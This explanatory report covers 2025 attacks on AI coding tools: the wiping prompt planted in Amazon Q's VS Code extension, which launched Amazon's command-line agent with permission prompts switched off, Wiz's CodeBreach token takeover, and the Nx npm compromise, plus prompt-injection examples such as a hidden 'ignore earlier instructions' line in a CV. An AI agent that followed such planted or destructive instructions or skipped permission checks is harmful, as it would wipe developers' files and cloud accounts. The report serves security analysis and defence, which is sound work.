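# Compromises of AI coding assistants and developer AI tools in 2025

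## How AI coding tools work and how code reaches its users

An AI coding assistant is a program built on a language model that reads, writes and often runs code for a developer. Early assistants mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. By 2025 they could carry out whole tasks, editing files and running commands on the developer's own machine. That year, attackers and security researchers found several ways to use the assistants against their users. An attacker got a destructive prompt into a release of the editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's assistant. Malware in the packages of Nx, a popular build system, used victims' own AI tools to search for secrets. Researchers also found flaws in AI code editors that let an outsider run commands on a developer's computer.

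The number of people exposed has grown since the 2025 attacks. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026 and found that 90% used AI coding agents at work at least once a week and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, and its daily figure looks high compared with Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), in which 40% of developers reported daily use in April. Among all Stack Overflow respondents, daily use was 37%, up from 14% in its 2025 survey, so the 2025 attacks came when only a minority used agents daily.

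### What an assistant can do on a developer's machine

A language model only produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions. If the output names a file to open, the program opens it and adds the contents to what the model reads next. If the output contains a command, the program runs it and adds the result. This repeats until the task is finished. Every action runs under the developer's user account, so the assistant can access whatever the developer can.

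A programmer's machine holds much more than code. Developers' tools usually connect to cloud providers and code hosts with an access token instead of a typed password. A token is a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as a particular user or service, and many tokens are stored in ordinary files. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude Code, lists SSH keys (which log a user in to remote servers), cloud credentials, browser profiles and command history among the sensitive data on a developer's disk. An assistant has legitimate reasons to read some of this data. Claude Code's default rules allow it to read a project's credentials file and send the credentials to the service they belong to, because developers need to do this to test code against a real service.

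Some assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q, are available as extensions, which are add-ons for a code editor such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, an extension has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs. A full AI editor, such as Cursor, has the assistant built in, so the same program opens a stranger's project and passes its contents to a model. A command-line agent, such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q CLI, is started from a terminal and can read files and run commands. Because it needs no window, another program can start it and give it a task in a single line of text. This is useful for automation, but malware has also used it.

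Assistants can connect to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), often by starting a local program. A project configuration file, stored with the code, may specify which programs an editor or assistant starts and which settings it uses. Because the file is copied with the project, a developer who opens a copied project may take on settings that somebody else picked. For this reason, VS Code has a feature called Workspace Trust, which lets the user decide whether code in a folder may run. Teams can also store Claude Code's permission settings with the project, according to Anthropic's documentation, but the program ignores a project file that would switch off permission checks entirely.

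### Permission prompts and bypass flags

A permission prompt shows the developer what an AI coding assistant is about to do, such as edit a file or run a command, and waits for an answer. Under Claude Code's earlier default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative", every file write and shell command needed approval. This was safe but tiresome, because developers couldn't start a long job and leave it to run unattended.

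A bypass flag is a start-up option that makes a command-line agent act without permission prompts. Claude Code's flag has the word "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic warns that the mode offers no protection against hostile text planted in what the model reads, and tells developers to use it only in isolated environments without internet access. The first time someone starts an interactive session with the flag, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility. Non-interactive runs, the kind another program would start, don't show this dialog.

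Vendors have since looked for a middle ground between asking the developer to approve actions and running without approval. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews the riskier actions in the developer's place and blocks those that appear to stem from hostile content. Anthropic says this does not guarantee safety. VS Code has a permission level called Autopilot that, according to GitHub (2026), lets agents act without checking in at every step. Most of the 2025 attacks happened under the older arrangement, in which the tool asked the developer for approval unless someone had set the flag to skip it.

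Permission prompts apply only to actions that the model's output triggers. The extension's own code runs with the editor's permissions as soon as the editor loads it, so anyone who can change that code can bypass the prompts.

### From a proposed change to an automatic update

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. One way to see where such an attack can begin is to follow one change to an open-source project on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and note the secret used at each step.

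An outsider who wants to fix a small bug copies the project, corrects the bug in the copy (a "fork") and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that the project's maintainers accept the change. The only secret involved is the token for the outsider's own account, and anyone can open an account.

The pull request usually starts the build pipeline, also called CI/CD, an automated service that tests, packages and publishes code. On GitHub, a workflow file lists the pipeline's steps. The pipeline has a temporary access token for the project and often other secrets that the maintainers have stored with it. Testing a change means running it, so the pipeline runs a stranger's code, and the damage that code could do depends largely on which secrets it can reach.

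GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that when a stranger proposes a change, the workflow's access depends on the event that starts it. Under the ordinary event, `pull_request`, GitHub gives the job a read-only token and withholds the other secrets. Under `pull_request_target`, the job gets the project's own token and access to its stored secrets. That is safe as long as the job runs only the project's existing code, for instance to label the proposal. But maintainers who want to run tests that need a secret often override the default and fetch the stranger's version. Building or testing that version runs whatever commands the stranger wrote into the build file. GitHub's *Compromised runners* notes that an attacker in that position can try to steal the secrets or use the token to change the project.

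Attackers often exploit the `pull_request_target` event. Filippo Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) sorted eighteen cases by root cause and traced five to `pull_request_target` or a similar event, the same number as to phishing. Valsorda advises never using `pull_request_target`. GitHub planned to start blocking it by default in public projects on 2 December 2026.

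If the maintainers accept the fix, one of them merges it, using an account with write access. For the next release, a workflow packs the code into a file and uploads it to a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript, or to an extension marketplace. The upload needs a publishing token, an access token that allows its holder to release new versions of a package or extension. Microsoft's *Publishing Extensions* describes how a developer creates one for the VS Code marketplace. In a walkthrough from Classmethod, a Japanese software company, the pipeline stores two publishing tokens as secrets, one for Microsoft's marketplace and one for Open VSX, an alternative marketplace.

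When someone publishes with a token like this, the registry checks the credential but not how the code was produced. Anyone who steals the token can therefore publish without a pull request, review or merge. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) describes how this happened to Nx in August 2025. The attackers used a `pull_request_target` flaw to steal the npm publishing token, then published their own versions.

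Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential. The maintainers name one workflow as the publisher, and at each release the pipeline proves its identity to the registry and uses a credential tied to that workflow. npm had offered this since 31 July 2025, less than four weeks before the Nx attack. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) states that npm then accepts releases only from the authorised workflow, but npm's documentation states that it also still accepts the older methods. If the documentation is right, a forgotten token keeps working after a project has switched, until somebody revokes it. A short-lived credential also does not help if the attacker's code is running inside the authorised workflow. The change is more recent for VS Code extensions, where the broadest kind of marketplace token stops working in December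 2026, according to a task in the issue tracker of the database company MongoDB.

Microsoft's marketplace scans each new extension version with several antivirus engines, runs it in a sandbox and signs it. The signature lets the editor check where the file came from and whether anyone altered it on the way, but not whether the uploader used a stolen token. VS Code then updates users to the highest version available without requiring a secret or, for most people, a decision. Before June 2026 this could happen as soon as a version appeared. The editor now waits two hours first, as Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Agent Session Sync, 1M Context Windows* (2026) reports, except for extensions from publishers on a trusted list that includes Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

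Code in a registry package could reach users even faster through a post-install script, which runs automatically when a developer installs the package. Andrew Nesbitt's *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) points out that npm let every package run these scripts, including packages pulled in by other packages, though only a tiny number need to. Since npm 12, the scripts run only if the project has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Stéphane Robert's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code* (2026) dates that release to 8 July 2026, eighteen months after the rival tool pnpm made the same change. In 2025, therefore, anyone who installed a tampered package with npm's default settings also ran any post-install script in it, under their own account and with their tokens on the same machine. Some of those tokens could publish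 other packages, which is how the Shai-Hulud worm spread between projects in September 2025.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads and then follows as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a harmless example in which a recruiter's program asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a job. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview, the model may well do so, even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system.

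The example resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instruction and the stranger's document as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything so far. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking which part is data or training the model to give priority to its instructions. They can also filter out suspicious phrases, but David C distrusts filters in particular, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection as programmers cured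 SQL injection.

The damage therefore depends on what the model's output can trigger. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. In the recruiter's case, the worst is a wasted interview. A coding assistant reads documentation, bug reports, web pages and replies from MCP servers, much of it written by strangers, and one of its tools runs commands. Planted text can therefore lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine. When researchers find a specific flaw of this sort in a product, it normally receives a CVE, the public identifier for a known security flaw.

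### Four parts an AI tool can play

An AI tool can play any of four parts in these attacks, and a single incident may involve more than one.

- An attacker ships a tampered tool. The assistant, or an add-on for it, already contains the hostile code or prompt when it arrives through its usual marketplace, as happened with Amazon Q. Leaving automatic updates switched on is enough to receive it.
- Malware uses the tool. Hostile code gets on to the machine by some other road, such as a post-install script, and starts the command-line agent it finds there, as in the Nx attack. Nobody has altered the agent, and a bypass flag, if it accepts one, removes the question that might have alerted its owner.
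- Planted material tricks the tool into running commands. The developer opens a project or asks about a web page, and the text or a project configuration file does the rest. The tool is genuine and the machine was clean beforehand.
- The tool works inside the build pipeline. Maintainers set an agent to sort bug reports or review pull requests, so it reads what strangers write while the project's own secrets, sometimes including the publishing token, are within its reach.

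## The destructive prompt shipped in Amazon Q's extension

On 17 July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code containing an outsider's code. When a user's editor loaded the extension, that code tried to start Amazon's command-line agent, Amazon Q CLI, and instruct it to wipe the machine and the user's cloud accounts. The attempt failed because of a syntax error. 404 Media made the incident public on 23 July in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, after hearing from the person responsible. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division that makes Amazon Q, later assigned the tampered version the identifier CVE-2025-8217.

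According to AWS, the attacker needed only a token with write access to the project's repository (the store of its code and history), not a publishing token or a careless reviewer, because Amazon's release process packaged whatever the repository held.

### How a pull request exposed a GitHub token

AWS built the extension with CodeBuild, its hosted service for testing and packaging code. CodeBuild connects to a code host such as GitHub and can start a build whenever somebody opens a pull request. AWS (2025) explained in a bulletin on the flaw that CodeBuild needs a repository credential to fetch the code and set up the notifications that start later builds.

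By default, that credential sat in the memory of the build environment, and the build ran whatever code the pull request contained. A contributor could therefore add a step that dumped the memory of a running process and extracted the token. GitHub's own pipeline withholds secrets from ordinary pull requests, but CodeBuild kept the credential in memory no matter who had written the code. Researchers at the Institute of Information Engineering, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, demonstrated the technique to AWS. When AWS investigated, it found that somebody had already used it on the repositories for the AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code, which holds the Amazon Q extension, and the AWS SDK for .NET.

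AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the extension's token "inappropriately scoped", meaning it had more permissions than it should have. It says the attacker used the token to commit code to the public repository, which a read-only token would not have allowed.

The attack doesn't need a maintainer's approval, because the build can start before anyone reads the pull request. According to The Stack, a technology news site, an attacker can open a harmless-looking pull request, add the hostile change, let the automatic build run it, and then overwrite the branch's history to remove the change. It is not known whether the Amazon Q attacker did this, because nobody has published the pull request used to take the token.

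### How the attacker hid the prompt

The fullest account of the next steps is Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, pieced it together from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity.

The attacker wanted to change a source file that runs when the extension starts. Amazon makes its releases from the main branch, and editing the file there would have made the prompt visible to anyone who read the code. So the attacker split the work into two commits (recorded changes).

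About 45 minutes before the first commit, an account called atonaamz added a "backup" of the file to a folder of scripts. Bargury found nothing harmful in it. An Amazon automation account then created a tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code, and named it "stability". In the first commit, an account called lkmanka58 edited the backup, replacing what looked like a leftover debugging line with a call to Amazon Q CLI that contained the prompt. The altered copy was available through the tag, so it did not need to appear on the main branch.

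The second commit changed the packaging script on the main branch so that it downloaded the altered backup from the tag and wrote it over the real file. The script did this only if a setting marked the build as a production build, so test builds contained the genuine file and testers would not have noticed the change. The commit also reused the message of an earlier, genuine commit by atonaamz about code completion, so a maintainer skimming the list of changes would have seen a familiar title, although the two commits changed different files.

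| Time (UTC), July 2025 | Event in the archived records |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | lkmanka58 opens an abusive complaint about Amazon Q in the repository |
| 13 July, 19:26 | atonaamz adds the backup file |
| 13 July, 19:41 | The automation account creates the "stability" tag |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 puts the prompt into the backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 adds the downloader to the packaging script |
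| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request removes the downloader |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| 21 July, 23:15 | lkmanka58 posts a cryptic complaint about coding agents, in Turkish, on GitHub's forum |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story |

According to these records, 1.84.0 was the newest version for about 31 hours. That roughly fits the "two days" that Lazzaro (2025) reported for Fortune in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*. Other press accounts give a much longer exposure. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, reported that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that the clean version followed on 24 July. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) gives the same dates. The archived timestamps are better evidence, and AWS's first bulletin, published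 at 6 pm Pacific time on 23 July, already described 1.85.0 as released. It was 24 July in UTC by then, which may explain the later date.

The earlier date looks worse for Amazon in one respect, because it means somebody removed the downloader just over five days before AWS told customers anything. Bargury noticed that three people reviewed the pull request that removed it, more than reviewed other pull requests from around that time, so the team probably knew by then that this was not a routine fix.

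### What the prompt asked for and how the extension called it

The prompt told the model that it was an AI agent with access to the file system and command line, and that its goal was to "clean a system to a near-factory state". According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), it also told the agent to keep going until the job was done. The agent was to clear the user's directories and then find the machine's AWS profiles, which store settings for logging in to cloud accounts. It was to use those profiles to shut down rented servers and delete stored data and user accounts. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, pointed out two odd details, that the agent was to skip hidden files and to log its deletions in a file on the machine it was wiping.

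JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes an added function that gave the prompt to the separate command-line agent as its task, rather than to the extension's own chat assistant. Two start-up options trusted all of the agent's tools in advance and switched off interaction with the user. Together they worked as a bypass flag, so the developer would not have been asked for permission before the first deletion. In the terms of the previous section, the attacker shipped a tampered tool that behaved like malware towards a second, genuine tool.

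The attacker's program launched the agent and gave it a task directly, as a legitimate automation script would. Most reports called this a prompt injection, but the attack was simpler, because no model had to mistake a stranger's text for its user's instructions. Training a model to distrust instructions in documents would therefore not have helped. A model might still have refused such a destructive task, but because of the syntax error, the incident gives no evidence either way.

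The number of people at risk is also unclear. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations counts every installation since the extension joined the marketplace, and no published figure shows how many machines received 1.84.0 in those 31 hours. The attack presumably also required a logged-in copy of the command-line agent, which AWS renamed Kiro CLI in November 2025.

### Whether the code ran

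AWS's description of the incident changed over two days. AWS first said, in a bulletin quoted by SC Media, that someone had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification". AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) gives a later version, in which AWS said it had found a commit aimed at running commands through Amazon Q CLI, but that improper formatting would have kept it from working. In the final version, dated 25 July, AWS said that the malicious code was distributed with the extension and "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* noted that this differed from AWS's first position, which was that the code had not affected production services or end users.

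Others said that the code had run. *CodeBreach*, by the research team at the cloud security company Wiz, states that the payload failed because of a typo but "did execute on end users' machines". Toulas mentioned similar reports in July, and The Stack wrote that people could see the faulty prompt executing on customers' computers.

The CVE record, whose description Amazon wrote, largely settles this. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the injected code executes when the extension starts, but a syntax error prevents it from calling Amazon Q CLI. The added function therefore ran on machines that loaded 1.84.0, but the command inside it that should have started the agent was malformed. AWS's "unsuccessful in executing" fits the command, and Wiz's "did execute" fits the function.

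The outer function matters more to customers because an outsider's code ran under their accounts, and they were safe only because of what that code happened to contain. According to iTnews, the attacker told 404 Media that the same access would have let them run real wiping commands directly, install a program that steals information, or keep long-term access to users' systems.

The official severity score is a modest 5.1 out of 10, with no impact on confidentiality. GCVE (2025), another copy of the record, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". These ratings describe the version that Amazon shipped, with its broken payload. They do not measure the danger of the access behind it. (The Stack attached the CVE number to CodeBuild, but the record covers the extension.)

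The attacker told 404 Media that they had broken the payload on purpose, calling it a wiper "designed to be defective" and meant to test whether Amazon would admit to bad security. There is no way to check this, since a deliberate error and a typo look the same in the code. The production-only switch and the borrowed commit message suggest that the attacker took great care to get the code to users, which fits either explanation.

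### What AWS could know about its customers

An Amazon spokesperson told reporters in July that the company had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted", and Amazon said much the same to Fortune in December. Quinn objected as soon as the first statement appeared, arguing that AWS was only assuming this. He said the prompt told the agent to record its deletions only in a file on the victim's computer, so AWS would have received no report of them. To confirm that nobody had lost data, he argued, the company would have had to search the temporary folders of every affected machine, which it could not access.

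The objection was sound against the 23 July statement, which gave no explanation, but it is weaker against the 25 July account. If the command could not start the agent, it failed the same way everywhere, and AWS could establish this from the code, without inspecting anyone's machine. Wiz, which had no reason to protect Amazon, agrees that the payload failed. The conclusion still depends on AWS's reading of that one error, and it covers only this payload. Customers have to take AWS's word that the same attacker shipped nothing else.

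Quinn's other complaint, that Amazon stayed silent, is better supported. Amazon withdrew 1.84.0 from the marketplace without a changelog note or an advisory, and Quinn learned of the problem from the press. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reported that AWS had not explained the delay on the record, and that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers for signs of trouble. A former AWS manager told the publication that the lack of communication was arguably a bigger misstep than the malicious code.

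The advice to customers was also inconsistent. The spokesperson described updating to 1.85 as "an added precaution", but in the final bulletin, Amazon told customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0 and any copies derived from it, because they still contained the malicious code. Automatic updates would have replaced the bad version for most ordinary users, but companies that pin their extensions to a fixed version or maintain their own variant needed the warning.

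The spokesperson also called the weakness a "known issue". Quinn took this to mean that Amazon had known about the problem but had not fixed it in time. AWS has not said when it first learned of the CodeBuild technique, and the phrase might only mean that the company knew of the issue by the time it made the statement.

### The attacker's story and the missing pull request

The attacker told 404 Media that they submitted a pull request from an ordinary account with no prior access and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Some readers took this to mean that Amazon had approved a malicious pull request. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon's AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) describes it that way. In a post written before AWS published its findings, Quinn assumes that a reviewer or an automatic rule merged the request.

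AWS found instead that the attacker took the token from a build and used it to commit code, so no reviewer had to approve the prompt. Both accounts still begin with a stranger's pull request and end with wide access to the repository. The phrase "on a silver platter" is boastful but not unfair, because the build exposed its token to the people whose code it tested. It is unclear whether the attacker had full administrative rights, because AWS has confirmed only that the token allowed the attacker to commit code.

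The attacker said the pull request came in late June, but SC Media dates it to 13 July. Bargury searched the archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the repository in June and found none. He later reported on his site, mbgsec, that there were no deleted pull requests from that month either. He did find that on 13 June the account had created its own repository and used it to try to assume an AWS role (a set of cloud permissions) called "code_whisperer", which resembles the former name of Amazon's assistant, CodeWhisperer. The attacker may have opened the pull request from another account, or may have misremembered or invented the date.

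Bargury put five questions to AWS through The Stack:

- When did the attacker obtain the two repositories' tokens, and where are the pull requests that did it?
- Did the token cover only the one repository or all of AWS's projects on GitHub?
- Which AWS repositories had the weakness, and for how long?
- What did AWS ask GitHub to delete, besides the issues already known to be gone?
- How did AWS find the intrusion, so that others can run the same searches?

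His timeline also does not explain how the second commit reached the main branch or who caused the automation account to create the tag. It is unclear whether atonaamz was an uninvolved developer whose work the attacker used as cover.

The evidence that might answer these questions has been disappearing. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other traces of the attacker, and the lkmanka58 account disappeared along with its repositories. Bargury could still read the two malicious commits because GH Archive had kept their identifiers, and GitHub shows a commit to anyone who has its identifier, even after the branch or tag is gone. Companies have an ordinary reason to take hostile code out of public view, but the missing pull requests would have shown other CodeBuild customers what to look for. AWS's bulletin gave them only general advice to search their logs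 for unusual activity by CodeBuild's credentials.

Bargury thinks the attacker was more skilled than the public ranting suggests. They struck on a Sunday, used an automation account that would not attract attention, studied the build scripts, and kept the payload separate from the downloader. He found it strange that someone with write access to such widely used tools would use it to draw attention, and he worried about quieter intrusions that nobody had announced. He said the CodeBuild weakness affected many more repositories than the two AWS named, and that he had seen accounts that seemed to be probing for it. Zenity benefits from such worries, and Bargury did not identify a second victim, but Wiz's later work partly supported his claim that more repositories were exposed.

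### Whether AI was the problem or "the bait"

Matt Moore, chief technology officer of Chainguard, which sells secured software components, told The Stack that this was a leaked credential followed by a supply-chain attack. "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait," he said. He blamed unmanaged credentials, poor isolation and a lack of further layers of defence, and argued that short-lived credentials, protected branches or mandatory commit signing might have prevented the attack. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, likewise told ReversingLabs that the fault lay with the token and the infrastructure around the AI. Others in the same article put more weight on the assistant, including Satyam Sinha, who runs the AI security company Acuvity. He argued that coding assistants have such deep access to files and credentials that a small operational mistake can quickly become serious.

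Moore is right about how the attacker got in. No step between the pull request and the release involved a language model, and the same method would have worked against any extension AWS built this way. He is also mostly right about the damage, because the attacker's code already ran with the permissions of the user's editor and could have deleted files without an agent. Amazon Q CLI would mainly have saved the attacker effort. The prompt only had to describe a goal in ordinary language, and the model would have identified which folders, profiles and cloud services each machine had, whereas the author of a conventional script would have had to anticipate them. Sinha's concern applies more to attacks in which the attacker has no code on the machine and has to rely on what the assistant can do.

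### CodeBreach

AWS responded to the July attack by adding protections against memory dumps to CodeBuild, for builds that run in containers without special privileges. It warned that the fix was partial, because a build that runs a contributor's code gives that code access to everything in the build environment. AWS therefore advised customers not to build pull requests from strangers automatically. Among other methods, it suggested an actor filter, which starts a build only if the person who opened the pull request is on a list of trusted users.

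In August 2025, prompted by the Amazon Q attack, researchers at Wiz checked how carefully organisations had set up that filter. CodeBuild projects can have a public page showing their settings, and Wiz found seven AWS-owned repositories with such pages. Four were active and built pull requests: the AWS SDK for JavaScript, two cryptographic libraries and a registry of open data. All four had a filter listing the GitHub user IDs of approved maintainers, so they looked safe at first.

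The filter was a regular expression, a pattern that software compares with text. AWS had left out the two characters that anchor the pattern to the beginning and end of the text, so the filter accepted any user number that contained an approved one. If the approved number were 123456, for example, a user with the number 987123456 would also pass.

The mistake was exploitable because GitHub assigns user numbers in sequence. Many accounts from 2008 have five-digit numbers, and recent accounts have nine-digit ones. Wiz measured about 200,000 new numbers a day. One new number in a million ends in any given six digits, so a number that passes for a particular maintainer's comes up roughly every five days if the maintainer's number has six digits, and about every fifty days if it has seven. The approved maintainers in the four repositories all had six- or seven-digit numbers.

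Wiz still had to claim the right account number while about two new accounts were appearing on GitHub every second. A test on GitHub's sign-up page blocks automated registration, so the researchers used GitHub Apps, which are integrations that come with a bot account that can open pull requests. They prepared 200 registrations in advance and completed them all at once when the live count was about 100 short of the target. One of the new bots received a number that contained a trusted maintainer's number. Wiz says it could repeat the method for each of the four repositories.

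The remaining steps resembled the Amazon Q attack. The bot opened a pull request on the JavaScript SDK that fixed a real bug and also added a new package. During the build, the package ran and dumped the memory of a process that AWS's July protection did not cover. That memory contained the GitHub token, a long-lived credential of the older "classic" type belonging to the automation account that publishes the SDK's releases on GitHub. The token could be used to manage the repository's collaborators, so the researchers invited their own account as an administrator. That access would have let them push code straight to the main branch, approve any pull request and copy the repository's secrets.

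An attacker could have used this to tamper with the JavaScript SDK, which has a new release every week, first on GitHub and then on npm. Wiz found the SDK in 66% of cloud environments, but that figure overstates the immediate reach because many of them would not have picked up a tampered release straight away. The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, is more alarming because it includes a recent copy of the SDK, and Wiz observed the SDK there in requests that carried users' credentials. The same token also had administrative rights over several related repositories, including three private ones. Taking over the other three repositories that had a faulty filter would have exposed three more GitHub accounts, including an AWS employee's personal account.

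Wiz stopped there and reported the takeover on 25 August. Within two days, AWS had anchored the filters and revoked the token, and in September it extended the memory protection. Both companies disclosed the takeover publicly on 15 January 2026. Wiz has since reported two more flaws in Amazon Q's editor plug-ins, which AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* covers.

AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) calls these "project-specific misconfigurations", not a flaw in CodeBuild. It adds that nobody introduced inappropriate code, no customer was affected, and the logs show no other use of the faulty filters. The description is fair for the filters, which AWS's own teams had written wrongly, but less convincing for the second half of the attack. CodeBuild kept the token in the memory of every build as standard, and AWS had to change the service twice to protect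 it. Wiz considers even the second change incomplete, since an attacker who gains higher privileges inside the build could still reach the token. AWS has also added an option to hold a pull request's build until a trusted person approves it in a comment, and Wiz recommends that customers rely on this kind of gate first.

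## How the Nx packages were taken over and what was stolen

The August 2025 attack on Nx began like the one on Amazon Q, with a stranger's pull request and an automated job that gave it too much access. But the Nx attacker stole a publishing token, and the code they released worked.

Nx works out which parts of a large codebase a change affects, then builds and tests only those parts. Developers install it from npm, and many also use Nx Console, its extension for VS Code. Strumpflohner (2025) put its use at about 6 million installs a week in *S1ngularity*, the post-mortem by the company behind Nx. Security companies gave lower figures for weekly downloads. Gooding (2025) gave 4.6 million in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, written for Socket, and Kurmi (2025) gave 4 million in *s1ngularity*, written for StepSecurity. A build pipeline may fetch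 the same package many times a day, so downloads are not a count of users, and not every install takes the newest version. Still, these figures average roughly 24,000 to 36,000 downloads an hour, and the malicious versions were available for about four hours.

### How a pull-request title led to the publishing token

Strumpflohner lists three conditions that made the attack possible. The newest was a workflow that the team merged on 21 August to check whether pull-request titles followed the project's format. The workflow also printed each title, and to do this GitHub pasted the title into a script before the shell (the program that carries out typed commands) ran the script. The shell runs text inside certain punctuation as a command, so an outsider could put a command in a title and the workflow would run it.

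The workflow used `pull_request_target`, an event for which GitHub gives a job the project's own token even when an outsider proposed the change. According to Nx's security advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces, the team knew, once they heard about the flaw, that an attacker could run commands through a pull request title. But the title check had no access to stored secrets, so they did not see how an attacker could steal any through it. They had overlooked the temporary token that GitHub gives the job.

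That token had both read and write access because the Nx repository still used GitHub's original default for workflow tokens. GitHub switched the default to read-only for new repositories in February 2023 but left existing ones unchanged. With a read-only token, commands hidden in a title would still have run, but they could not have changed the repository or started other workflows.

The remaining condition was in the workflow that released Nx's packages and had access to the npm publishing token. The team had set up this workflow so they could start it by hand to publish trial versions from pull requests. GitHub also lets a program with a write-access token start such a workflow remotely and choose which branch's code it runs.

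Nx's branch rules would have stopped the attacker from using the GitHub token to change the main branch or other important branches, and GitHub withheld the npm token from workflows running in outsiders' copies of the project. The attacker got around both protections by creating a new branch inside Nx's own repository and running the release workflow there.

### Why removing the flaw from the main branch was not enough

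Security researcher Adnan Khan pointed out the title flaw in a post on X about six hours after the team merged it. The team noticed the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour, so the flaw was on that branch for about 23 hours. Seven minutes later they enabled CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, which found no critical vulnerabilities, presumably because the main branch was already clean.

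The attacker struck two days later. Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the workflow from the branch that the pull request asks to merge into, and whoever opens the request chooses that branch. Any older branch with its own copy of the title check was therefore still open to attack. Nx believes the attacker targeted such a branch. The team cannot inspect the pull request because it has since disappeared, but on 27 August they reproduced the attack this way and then updated all the outdated branches.

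After Nx had fixed the default branch and tightened its npm publishing rules, researchers at GitHub Security Lab found old copies of the vulnerable workflow on two other branches. One belonged to the 21.4 release line, which included the last safe version before the attack. The Lab called the fix insufficient but judged the remaining risk limited because publishing to npm now required two-factor authentication.

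Gooding argues that Khan's post gave attackers a head start by explaining how to use the bug to steal an npm token. That is plausible, since the theft came less than three days after the post, but there is no evidence that the attacker read it. The post also led to the workflow's removal from the main branch within a day. A private report might have led to the same incomplete fix, with fewer people knowing to check the old branches. Nx had an email address for reporting vulnerabilities, but its open-source project had no security policy directing people to it until after the attack.

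### From the stolen token to the malicious releases

At 20:50 UTC on 24 August, the attacker committed code that would send the npm token to an outside web address during a release. At 21:04 they opened a pull request with commands in its title. The title check ran the commands, which took the job's read/write token and used it to start the release workflow with the attacker's changes. Because the workflow ran in Nx's own repository, GitHub supplied the npm token, and the altered code sent that token out. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attacker appears to have collected it through webhook.site, a public service that records data sent to a given address.

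The attacker had deleted the record of the release run by 21:11, seven minutes after opening the pull request. The Nx team worked this out from GitHub's audit logs on 27 August, when someone pointed out the suspicious commit.

After two days with no visible activity, the attacker used the token at 22:32 UTC on 26 August to publish version 21.5.0 of the main package, nx, along with tampered versions of several related packages. Over roughly the next two hours they released more, for a total of nineteen malicious versions of eight packages. Eight of these were versions of nx, four in the 20 release line and four in the 21 line, so projects that had stayed on the older line could also install one.

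These uploads lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, because they did not come through Nx's release workflow. Recent genuine versions of Nx had it, but npm still accepted versions without it. Strumpflohner credits the missing record with revealing the attack, although the timeline in OSV shows that users raised the alarm first. The missing record mainly helped the team see that the packages had not come from their own pipeline.

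A user gave the first public warning in a GitHub issue opened at 00:30 UTC on 27 August. Seven minutes later the attacker released two more versions. A member of the Nx team saw the issue at 01:58, and npm removed the tampered versions of six packages at 02:44, after another user contacted its support staff.

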